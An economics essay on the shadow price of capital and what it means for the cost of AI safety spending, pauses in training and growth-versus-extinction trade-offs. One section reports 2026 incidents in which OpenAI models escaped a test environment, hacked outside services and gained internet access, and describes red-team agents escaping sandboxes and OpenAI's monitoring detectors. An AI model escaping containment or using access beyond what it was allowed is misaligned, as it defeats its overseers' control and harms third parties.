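Critics of the SPC point out that nobody knows how much investment a given policy displaces. Broughel notes that this depends partly on how far the policy raises interest rates, how much more people save in response, and whether the project uses workers and equipment that would otherwise have been idle. These are all hard to measure. But when the SPC is 1.12, the largest possible error from getting α wrong is 12 percent of the cost, which is less than the uncertainty about most benefits. At 1.60, it would be 60 percent, and the objection would be much more serious.

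Open capital markets may make the adjustment unnecessary for a single country. If the American government borrows a billion dollars from foreign savers, American companies can still make the investments they had planned. The country repays the loan later out of its consumption, so there is no lost capital to count. This is the argument for the SPC of 1.0 in the 2023 draft, while 1.2 represents an economy in which capital hardly crosses borders. The lower value is less suitable for the world as a whole, because foreign savers who lend to the American government may invest less elsewhere. An analyst who counts everyone's interests has to include that loss.

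Supporters of a market rate, or of a weighted average of market rates, have a more basic objection to the method. The SPC depends on r_c, and choosing r_c for a whole society involves judging how much the future should count. Economists such as Harberger, Jenkins and Burgess want to measure efficiency instead. They ask whether a project's winners could compensate its losers and still be better off, and they compare how the economy would develop with and without the project. Their method is also simpler to use, since an analyst doesn't have to trace every cost and benefit to consumption or investment.

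Some economists who favour the market approach accept that the shadow price of capital (SPC) is more general. Broughel reports that Harberger agreed with two other panellists at a 2019 conference that a shadow price is more often correct. Peter Abelson accepts the principle but considers it impractical for general use. Burgess would multiply costs by a factor similar to the SPC when a project's benefits are not like cash.

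The market rate still has an advantage when the government could keep the money invested itself. Suppose a project uses one dollar of capital and returns $1.30 of new capital in ten years, with r_c at 2 percent and r_i at 3.1 percent. The SPC applies equally to the cost and the benefit, so it cancels out. The project passes because a dollar growing at 2 percent would reach only $1.22. But a dollar left in a government fund, with all returns reinvested, would have grown to $1.36. The SPC method compares the project with what taxpayers would have done, which includes spending part of the returns along the way. If the government has such a fund and would keep reinvesting the returns, the project should have to beat $1.36.

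## The shadow price of capital when returns are very high

A 30 percent return on capital does not by itself make safety spending expensive. The shadow price of capital (SPC) depends on the gap between the return on capital (r_i) and the consumption discount rate (r_c):

SPC = 1 + (r_i − r_c) / (r_c + μ − s(r_i + μ))

If the two rates are equal, the SPC is 1, even when both are 100 percent. The next table applies the formula to returns that an AI boom might bring. The figures are illustrative, with depreciation (μ) set at 10 percent a year.

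| r_i | r_c | Tax rate that would explain the gap | Saving rate (s) | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 2% | 35% | 22% | 1.12 |
| 30% | 30% | none | 22% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 100% | none | 22% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 13% | 35% | 22% | 1.43 |
| 30.8% | 20% | 35% | 22% | 1.51 |
| 100% | 65% | 35% | 22% | 1.69 |
| 30% | 15% | 50% | 22% | 1.93 |
| 30% | 10% | 67% | 22% | 2.79 |
| 30% | 5% | 83% | 22% | 5.03 |
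| 30% | 5% | 83% | 40% | no limit |

With a 35 percent tax, the SPC rises from 1.12 at today's rates to 1.51 when r_c is 20 percent. The wedge is then about ten times as wide, at 10.8 percentage points instead of 1.1. But the loss also fades more than twice as fast, at 21 points a year instead of 9.1, because people discount later consumption more heavily. At extremely high returns, depreciation hardly matters and the wedge and the rate of fading grow in proportion, so the SPC levels off at 0.78/(0.65 − 0.22), or about 1.8.

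The SPC can be higher in an ordinary economy than in a boom. For example, it is 1.60 in an ordinary economy where r_i is 7 percent and r_c is 2 percent. The SPC depends on the gap between the two rates relative to how quickly the loss fades.

If taxes alone caused the gap behind the SPC of 5, the tax rate would be 83 percent. Newell and colleagues recommend checking whether the implied tax rate is plausible, and they reject 57 and 71 percent as too high, so 83 percent would fail too. Unequal access to investments could also cause the gap, since households that live on slowly growing wages and cannot invest may have an r_c of 5 percent. But these households lose the returns on cancelled investment only if they would have received them, for instance through a public fund. If the returns would have gone to owners of capital whose own r_c is 30 percent, the owners' loss is worth only one dollar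 per dollar cancelled. An analyst who discounts that loss at the wage earners' rate overstates it fivefold.

Part of the 30 percent may also compensate investors for risk. If half of it does, r_i is 15 percent for this purpose, and the SPC falls from 5.0 to 2.1.

### When the losses add up to infinity

In the last row of the table, a missing dollar of capital would have produced 40 cents in its first year. People would have consumed 24 cents and saved 16. Since only 10 cents of the capital would have worn out, the gap in the capital stock and the lost consumption both grow by 6 percent a year. But at an r_c of 5 percent, the present value of a dollar of consumption falls by only about 5 percent with each year of delay. Each year's loss is therefore worth slightly more today than the loss of the year before. The present value of the losses is $5 over the first twenty years and $38 over the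 first century, and it keeps growing without limit.

The sum diverges because the formula assumes that the 25-point gap between the two rates lasts forever, not because a dollar of capital is infinitely valuable. If the gap lasts ten years and then closes, people lose consumption worth $2.39 during those years. By then the missing dollar would have grown to $1.79 of capital, worth $1.10 today, so the SPC is about 3.5. With the saving rate at 22 percent, the same assumption lowers the SPC from 5.0 to 2.8. An analyst who uses a large gap therefore has to say how long it will last.

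Extinction risk also lowers the SPC. As in the earlier example, an extinction hazard of 10 percent a year raises the discount rate from 5 to 16.7 percent. The SPC then drops from 5.0 to 1.7, and it becomes 2.25 in the case with no limit. People who consider AI very dangerous should therefore put a lower price on the capital that safety work displaces than people who consider it harmless.

### Ethics and the saving rate

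If output is proportional to capital, explosive growth requires a saving rate much higher than 22 percent. If each dollar of capital produced 40 cents a year and people saved 22 percent of that, they would reinvest 8.8 cents while 10 cents of capital wore out, and the economy would shrink.

The formula becomes simpler in such an economy. The missing dollar would have grown at the same rate, g, as the whole capital stock, and people would have consumed the same fraction of it each year as they consume of all capital, C/K. Adding up the losses gives

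SPC = (C/K) / (r_c − g)

Investors use the same formula to value a share whose dividends grow steadily.

Suppose people save 60 percent of output. Each dollar of capital then provides 16 cents of consumption a year, and the economy grows at 24 − 10, or 14 percent. The return on capital is 30 percent. If ρ is 1 percent and all rates compound continuously, the SPC depends on η as follows:

| η | r_c | SPC |
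|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 16 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.55 |

The economy is the same in every row. At η = 1, extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, so the analyst would conclude that people save far too little, and a dollar moved from consumption into investment is worth $16. At η = 3, the analyst would conclude that they save too much and that cancelling some investment would be a gain. People who were free to invest at a 30 percent return and chose to save 60 percent of output would be acting as if η were 2.07, the value at which the SPC is exactly 1.

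A shadow price of capital (SPC) of 16 therefore mainly implies that society saves too little, and it applies to spending on a restaurant meal as much as to spending on safety research. An analyst who accepts that figure should first look for ways to encourage saving, and should pay for safety out of consumption, where each dollar spent still costs only a dollar of consumption.

A low η also makes survival more valuable, because the extra consumption in a richer future matters more to people. But this offsets little of the increase in the SPC. Jones's $10 million per life, spread over 40 remaining years, makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of present consumption. On that basis, 40 years of life in this growing economy are worth about a third more at η = 1 than at η = 2, while the SPC is 15 times as high.

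Taxes can have a larger effect in this economy than in the first table. With a return of 30 percent, a 35 percent tax and an η of 2, consumption grows 9.25 percent a year and people save 48 percent of output. The SPC is then 2.0 instead of 1.5.

An SPC in this range lowers the amount of safety worth buying, but not to zero. In the corrected version of Jones's model with a 10 percent risk of extinction, the best level of safety spending is 20.8 percent of GDP when all the money comes from investment and the SPC is 1. It falls to 15 percent at an SPC of 1.5 and 10.8 percent at an SPC of 2. Above an SPC of about 4.2, society should not pay for any safety out of investment, although it could still pay out of consumption.

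### How soon the benefit arrives

The SPC matters most for benefits that come soon. The next table shows this with r_c at 20 percent and an SPC of 1.5, assuming that the whole cost falls on investment and that people consume the benefit.

| Years until the benefit | Benefit needed per dollar | Equivalent single rate | Benefit needed when discounting at r_i (30.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | 80% | $1.31 |
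| 2 | $2.16 | 47% | $1.71 |
| 5 | $3.73 | 30% | $3.82 |
| 10 | $9.29 | 25% | $14.60 |
| 30 | $356 | 22% | $3,130 |

At these rates, discounting at r_i is nearly correct for a benefit five years away, but for one thirty years away it sets the required benefit nearly nine times too high. An analyst could therefore reasonably use r_i to evaluate a safety measure meant to prevent property damage around 2031, but not one meant to prevent damage in the 2050s.

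When the benefit is survival, the delay matters much less, because survival becomes worth more dollars as people get richer. In the earlier example, spending $560 per person had to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.0083 percentage points. If all of that money comes out of investment and the shadow price of capital is 1.5, the cost rises to $840 and the required reduction to 0.0125 points. The required reduction is the same whether the danger is five or thirty years away, as long as survival past that date is worth the same $6.72 million to each person today.

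### What different safety measures displace

If the shadow price of capital is 1.5, a dollar of safety spending costs between $1.00 and $1.50, depending on where the money comes from. It costs $1.00 if the money comes from a tax on consumption and close to $1.50 if it comes from a tax on AI chips. If the share of the cost that falls on investment equals the saving rate, a dollar of research funded by general taxes costs $1.11 at a saving rate of 22 percent and $1.25 at 50 percent.

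If skilled people are scarce, the cost of safety research depends on more than where the money comes from. A government could fund the research with a sales tax and still hire most of its researchers away from companies that build AI models. Consumers would pay the tax, but the research would displace investment. The cost would then be closer to $1.50 until universities and companies had trained more people.

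Moving computing power from capability work to safety work displaces investment more directly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates how much computing power one safety measure takes. OpenAI has automated systems that watch its most capable models for unauthorised behaviour while they train or use tools. Simple detectors check every step and pass suspicious cases to investigators that use more computing power. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, although the share varies widely. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips would use about a sixth of the computing power for the activity and its monitoring on the monitoring itself.

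Nearly all of that cost is lost investment if the chips would otherwise have been used to train new models, but it is mostly lost consumption if they would have been used to answer questions from the public. Chips also lose their value faster than most equipment, so losing one reduces output for less time. With a return of 30 percent and a 35 percent tax, raising depreciation from 10 to 30 percent a year lowers the shadow price of capital (SPC) from 1.51 to 1.29. But training may produce knowledge that outlasts the chips and that other companies can use, which would raise the return to society.

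### The OpenAI pauses of 2026

A pause in training delays what the chips produce, but the company still has the chips. Suppose a company owns $1 billion of chips that earn 30 percent a year after 30 percent depreciation. They produce about $600 million a year, so two idle weeks cost $23 million. If the company would have reinvested that entire amount and the shadow price of capital is 1.5, society loses about $35 million. Treating the whole $1 billion as cancelled investment would put the cost at $1.5 billion, more than forty times too high.

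In practice, a pause in training may not leave the chips idle. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training for two weeks while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which models improve through feedback on their behaviour, for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

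OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

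OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Even an exact figure for the company's losses would differ from the cost to society. If a customer who wanted Astra bought a competitor's model instead, OpenAI lost the sale, but the customer lost only the difference in quality. The same applies to investment, since a competitor that trained its own model during those two weeks made part of the progress that OpenAI gave up.

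According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the company slowed down so that it could work faster on safeguards. It moved its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. The pause therefore shifted some computing power and engineering time from one kind of investment to another, and the loss on those resources is only the difference between the two investments' value to society.

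The results of a second pause are clearer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended the training and internal use of its most advanced models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

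One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Everyone who uses the repaired version benefits, so at least part of the pause's benefit went to people outside the company. It is harder to judge how much the pause reduced the danger from OpenAI's own models. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

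### Bostrom's estimate of the cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), the most detailed recent analysis of how long to delay advanced AI, measures the loss from waiting in lives and does not include capital. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years if it did not kill everyone. People alive today would then live longer on average if it were launched now than if it were never launched, as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

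Most of the paper is about launching later. Let p_0 be the risk of extinction from an immediate launch, and let safety research reduce it at a rate δ per year. People die at a rate m_0 of 2.5 percent a year before the launch and m_1 of 0.07 percent after a successful one. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best time to wait is

t = (1/δ) × ln[p_0 × (m_0 + ρ + δ) / (m_0 − m_1)]

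or zero if this is negative. With a risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, and no pure time preference, the answer is 9.4 years. If the risk is only 5 percent, it's best to launch immediately. Waiting also achieves little when safety research makes hardly any progress, and when progress is very fast the waiting is soon over. Long delays make sense only between these extremes and when the initial risk is high.

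Bostrom then adds pure time preference of 1.5, 3 or 5 percent, which can make the launch earlier or later. People who care less about the distant future put less weight on the centuries of life that a successful launch would bring, which is a reason to wait. But if life after the launch is also much better than life today, they have a reason to launch sooner. The 9.4 years and both results for 3 percent in the next table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The other figures come from applying Bostrom's formulas to further cases, again with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year.

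| Quality of life after the launch | No time preference | ρ = 3% | ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 20.7 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 2.0 years |

The last column shows what would happen if an analyst took a discount rate of 30 percent from an explosively growing economy and used it for ρ. The best delay would be anywhere from two to twenty years, depending on the assumed quality of life. These answers would mean little, because ρ in Bostrom's formula should include only pure time preference. Almost all of the 30 percent reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and a year of life doesn't lose value that way.

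Bostrom's death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average life expectancy, but it assumes the same risk of death every year, whereas most people alive today will die in old age. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. Over two weeks, that is 2.4 million people, or 0.03 percent of the population, while his model implies 0.1 percent.

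By this rough test, a pause that delays superintelligence everywhere by two weeks saves more of the people alive today than die because of the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. This assumes that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths at once.

The losses from a pause include growth as well as lives. In the economy that grows 14 percent a year, a two-week standstill lowers consumption by 0.54 percent from then on. At η = 2, that loss is worth 13 days of present consumption. If survival is worth 120 years of consumption, the pause must reduce risk by another 0.03 percentage points to make up for the lost growth. At η = 1, the loss is worth 196 days and the further reduction needed is 0.45 percentage points. The choice of η therefore determines whether lost growth or lost lives is the larger loss, just as it determines whether the SPC is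 1 or 16 in this economy. A pause at a single company would cause much smaller losses of both kinds, but it would also affect the risk much less.

Bostrom expects a pause to achieve most soon after AI systems become capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In that version of the model, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. He would move quickly to reach that stage, in some cases faster than developers would by default. OpenAI's September pause is a small example of how much researchers can learn in 11 days of testing a real system.

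Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, two of which involve capital. A pause could cause a recession, or companies could keep building chips and improving their methods during the pause, then use everything at once when it ends. In the second case, the pause displaces hardly any investment, so it appears to cost little, but the sudden jump in capability afterwards could be more dangerous than steady progress. A leading company that pauses alone avoids many of these problems, but Bostrom estimates its lead at a few months, which limits how long it can wait.

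In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. They also count only people alive today. In a 2003 article, he showed that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

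### Safety also preserves capital

Analyses usually count lost investment only as a cost of safety spending, but an AI accident could also destroy capital such as factories, power grids and data centres. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of an accident that would destroy 1 percent of the world's $450 trillion of capital by one percentage point. The measure saves $45 billion of capital on average, which is worth $67.5 billion of consumption if the shadow price of capital is 1.5.

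When a measure displaces capital now and preserves capital later, the SPC cancels out. With r_c at 20 percent, each dollar of displaced investment then has to preserve $6.19 of capital in ten years. The benefit would have to be $9.29 if people consumed all of it, or $7.43 if half were consumed and half were preserved capital.

Saving lives can preserve capital too, partly because people who live longer save more. Newell and colleagues point out that it also reduces the loss of human capital, the skills and knowledge that make people productive. When an accident kills some people, the survivors lose part of what the victims would have produced, invested and paid in taxes. The value the victims placed on their own lives may not include all of this loss, so an analyst can add the missing part and multiply whatever portion of it would have been invested by the SPC.

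Extinction is different because nobody would be left to use the capital. Capital that survives along with humanity is valuable only for what it helps people consume, and the value of survival already includes that consumption. Adding the world's $450 trillion of capital to the benefit of preventing extinction would count that consumption twice.

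## Is safety spending a substitute for saving?

A government cannot invest a dollar it spends on safety research, so safety and saving compete for the same money. Goods that compete for money can still be complements, which means that having one makes the other more useful. Butter is worth more to someone who has bread, for example, even though both use up the shopper's budget. Goods are substitutes if having plenty of one makes the other less useful, as with butter and margarine.

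Whether safety and saving are complements in this sense depends on the disaster that safety spending would prevent. Nobody can enjoy savings after human extinction, but after a smaller accident, savings help people replace what they lost.

### How savings change the value of safety

In the two-period model from earlier, let w be the later wealth that savings grow into, and let p(x) now be the probability of any disaster, not only extinction. One more unit of safety spending lowers it by −p'(x) and so brings a later benefit of

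−p'(x) × (wellbeing without the disaster − wellbeing after it)

Safety and saving are complements if this benefit rises with w, and substitutes if it falls.

After extinction there is no wellbeing, so the bracket is just V(w), all the wellbeing that survivors would have. The benefit changes with wealth by

−p'(x) × V'(w) > 0

Under extinction risk, safety spending and saving are complements, because each makes the other more valuable. Safety spending is worth more when people are richer, because they lose more if humanity dies out. Saving is worth more when people spend more on safety, because they enjoy their savings only if they survive. If p(x) is the probability of extinction given safety spending x, and V(w) is the value of surviving with wealth w, then a unit of later wealth is worth (1 − p(x)) × V'(w). An extra unit of safety spending raises that value by −p'(x) × V'(w), and an extra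 unit of wealth raises the value of safety spending by the same amount.

Now suppose the disaster is an accident that destroys property worth a fixed sum L and kills nobody. The benefit of safety then changes with wealth by

−p'(x) × [u'(w) − u'(w − L)] < 0

A dollar matters more to people who have just lost L than to people who haven't, so the bracket is negative. Savings cushion the loss and make preventing it less urgent, so here safety and saving are substitutes.

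If the disaster instead takes a fraction f of whatever people own, the change is

−p'(x) × w^(−η) × [1 − (1 − f)^(1−η)]

The bracket is positive if η is below 1, zero if η is 1 and negative if η is above 1. Doubling everyone's wealth doubles the dollars at stake but makes each dollar matter less. These two effects cancel when η is 1. When η is 2, doubling wealth makes each dollar matter a quarter as much, so people have half as much wellbeing to lose.

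The next table shows how doubling later wealth changes the wellbeing that safety protects. For extinction, it assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's living standards, the figure Jones uses in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

| What the disaster takes | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's life | +14% | +12% | +8% |
| A fixed sum, half of original wealth | −35% | −58% | −83% |
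| Half of whatever people own | +41% | no change | −50% |

An AI takeover that left people alive could resemble extinction in that savings would offer no protection. If survivors kept only a fixed minimum m however much they had saved, the benefit of safety would depend on u(w) − u(m), which rises with w.

### Why wealth adds little to the value of survival

The extinction row of the table is positive at every η, but the percentages are small. If η is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer. At η = 2 and with Jones's value of life, the wellbeing from a year of life is

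u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption relative to today's. A year is worth 6 now, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. Even infinite consumption would bring it only to 7, or 17 percent above today's value. At η = 3 the ceiling is only 8 percent above today's value. At η = 1 there is no ceiling, and a tenfold rise in consumption adds 38 percent.

Competition for money is a much stronger effect than the complementarity. Suppose everyone saves an additional 1 percent of this year's consumption. At η = 2, giving up another dollar this year hurts about 2 percent more, so safety spending has to achieve 2 percent more to be worthwhile. If people were already saving the right amount, the additional saving improves their future by only as much as they gave up, a hundredth of a year's consumption. If survival is worth 120 years of consumption, this raises the value of survival by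 0.008 percent. The competition for money is therefore about 240 times as strong as the complementarity.

A society that decides to save more should usually spend a little less on safety for now, even when the danger is extinction. The result is different when people become richer without first having to consume less.

### How much risk people would accept for growth

Jones asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The best time to stop is when

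value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

The right side is 10, and the value today is 6. At η = 1, a year of life becomes worth 10 years of consumption only after consumption has risen 55-fold, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. At η = 2, the value reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57 percent, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. At η = 3, the acceptable total risk is 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start the AI in any of these cases.

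Jones also considers a single decision. AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent unless it kills everyone at the start. He calculates the highest risk at which society should go ahead:

| η | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In his August 2025 slides, Jones summarises the acceptable risk as 33 percent at η = 1 and 2 percent or less at η = 2 or 3. His 2023 draft gives somewhat higher figures for η = 2, as quoted above.

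These limits also measure how strongly wealth and safety complement each other. If 35 percent is the highest risk society will accept, the future with AI must be worth 1/0.65, or 1.54, times the future without it. Faster growth therefore raises the wellbeing that safety protects by 54 percent. The increase is only 5 percent at η = 2 and 2 percent at η = 3.

Longer lives add much more to wellbeing than wealth does. Jones assumes a yearly death rate of 1 percent and a discount rate of 1 percent, so a constant stream of wellbeing is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its yearly value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67, times. For that gain alone, people should accept a 25 percent risk of extinction, however rich they are. Safety research is therefore a much stronger complement to medical progress than to saving.

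Giving more weight to the distant future strengthens the effect. With a lower discount rate, Jones finds an acceptable risk above 90 percent if AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate. The figure is this high partly because he keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. In another example, where the number of births each year is fixed, the acceptable risk is close to 50 percent.

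The same pattern appears when society can pause. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post, considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. When η is low, people gain more from growth and would run the AI for longer, so they also gain more from making it safer.

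Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about AI that takes over economic decisions. In their central case, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and η is 1.5. They find that society should develop such AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were instead certain but delayed, society should go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away.

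Their results are extremely sensitive to η. At η = 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable. The acceptable risk falls to 45 percent at η = 1 and to about 0.001 percent at η = 2, far below Jones's 4.9 percent, even though AI brings faster growth in their model.

Most of that difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to a subsistence level at which life is only just worth living. Their published figures match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could subsist on one dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth far more than Jones assumes. The last column of the next table shows an independent calculation that keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

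| η | Acceptable risk they report | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Acceptable risk still falls as η rises, but much less steeply, and AI would not have to be almost perfectly safe before people used it. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the model uses η to describe both how people trade consumption now against consumption later and how they regard extinction. It may be a poor guide to the latter. The people who decide whether to use a dangerous AI may also be less cautious than everyone else.

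Their finding that society spends too little on safety depends less on the value of life. At η = 1, they calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still 80 percent. Both figures are high because people would be paying out of a rapidly growing income. At 30 percent growth, people who gave up 87.5 percent would return to today's consumption within seven years.

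Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with an estimated $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. About 400 people worked on making AI follow human goals in 2022. They acknowledge that the field has grown since then, but so has the number of people making AI more capable. The comparison makes underinvestment likely, but it doesn't show how much more to spend, which depends on how much each additional dollar lowers the risk.

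### How growth pays for safety

Growth makes safety cheaper in terms of wellbeing because richer people miss a dollar less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out what this does to the danger over time. They assume that people could consume an amount A if they ignored safety, and that A rises with technology. People keep a share q of it and give up the rest to reduce risk. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, is

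h = h_0 × A^a × q^b

Here a measures how much new technology adds to the danger, and b measures how much restraint reduces it. Because consumption C equals A × q, the formula can also be written as h_0 × A^(a−b) × C^b. If b is larger than a, society can become safer as technology advances, without consuming less than before, by putting the additional output into safety.

Once society spends anything on safety, the best policy balances the gain from consuming slightly more against the greater danger:

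C^(1−η) = b × h × v

where v is the value of civilisation's future. Solving for the danger gives

h = C^(1−η) / (b × v)

If η is above 1, v approaches a ceiling while C^(1−η) keeps falling, so growth drives the danger towards zero. A richer society can spend far more on safety because further consumption becomes easy to give up, even though wealth adds little to the value of survival. If η is 1 or less, the danger does not fall fast enough in this model, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

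In an example where η is 1.5 and technology improves 2 percent a year, the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today. That risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, eventually by 0.4 percent a year. Humanity's chance of never suffering one is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of risk.

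Explosive growth would have a larger effect. Under the same formula, growth of 30 percent a year would reduce the danger by 6 percent a year in the long run. If the danger started at 0.2 percent a year and fell at that 6 percent rate from then on, the chance of survival would be 97 percent, compared with 61 percent if it fell 0.4 percent a year. This illustration assumes that safety policy could keep pace with such rapid change.

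In the example with 2 percent growth, society should spend nothing on safety until the danger peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this unappealing and trace it to the assumption that the first dollars of safety spending achieve little. If those dollars were highly effective, spending would start while the danger was still rising. The model therefore gives little support for postponing safety measures that are cheap and effective.

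### When growth can come first

Some economists conclude that society should grow first and buy more safety once it is richer. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* that standing still is dangerous too. If technology stayed as it is today and the risk of a catastrophe stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one occurring would reach about 50 percent within 700 years and eventually approach certainty. Faster growth shortens the time people live with each dangerous technology. It also makes them richer sooner and gives them a better future to protect.

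The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) updates the model and similarly finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety, so society does not have to choose between them.

This argument holds only if extra safety spending is effective enough. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), an earlier version with separate industries for consumption and safety, shows that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises quickly with the size of the economy and research soon runs into diminishing returns. The 2024 version rules out the worst of these cases by assuming that b is larger than a.

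The danger also has to come from having a technology, not from developing it. If each invention carries its own one-time risk, faster research brings those risks forward but leaves the total unchanged. If running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the risk, as the 2025 version acknowledges in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth and not from consumption, so richer people's willingness to consume less may not reduce them much.

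Safety also has to advance along with other technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. Safety in this example improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology develops. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, total risk over all time is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If faster progress makes A grow in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. AI could follow this second pattern if more computing power quickly made it more capable while safety tests and new laws still took years.

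Someone also has to choose the policy for everyone. In a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objects that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are. Greater wealth would not end the race between AI companies either.

Explosive growth from AI makes these conditions harder to meet, because the wealth would come from the dangerous technology itself. If the danger is greatest when companies first deploy such AI, society would have to pay for safety before it became rich. The argument for growing first is stronger for dangers that last for decades after AI has made people richer, such as engineered diseases.

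How far ahead people look also matters. Suppose society can either live with a 0.1 percent annual risk of destruction indefinitely, or face a 10 percent annual risk for five years and then be safe forever. Waiting gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, while going ahead gives 59 percent. Over periods longer than about 530 years, going ahead gives the better chance. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore prefer to wait, while someone who cares equally about all future generations would prefer to go ahead, unless waiting made the dangerous period safer.

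## Is safety spending a form of insurance?

An insurance policy pays out after a loss, but most AI safety spending goes toward preventing one. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished three ways of dealing with a risk. A shop owner worried about fire can buy market insurance, which pays her if the shop burns. She can also install sprinklers so that a fire does less damage (self-insurance), or replace the old wiring so that a fire is less likely (self-protection).

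Extinction leaves nobody to collect a payout or rebuild, so the only useful precaution is to lower its probability. Research on making AI systems follow human intentions is therefore self-protection. Food reserves, spare transformers and power grids that can run without a network connection would help people who survived an AI attack, so paying for them is insurance in the ordinary sense. Some measures do both. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives the example of good brakes, which make a crash both less likely and less severe. Monitoring that catches an escaping AI system early could also do both.

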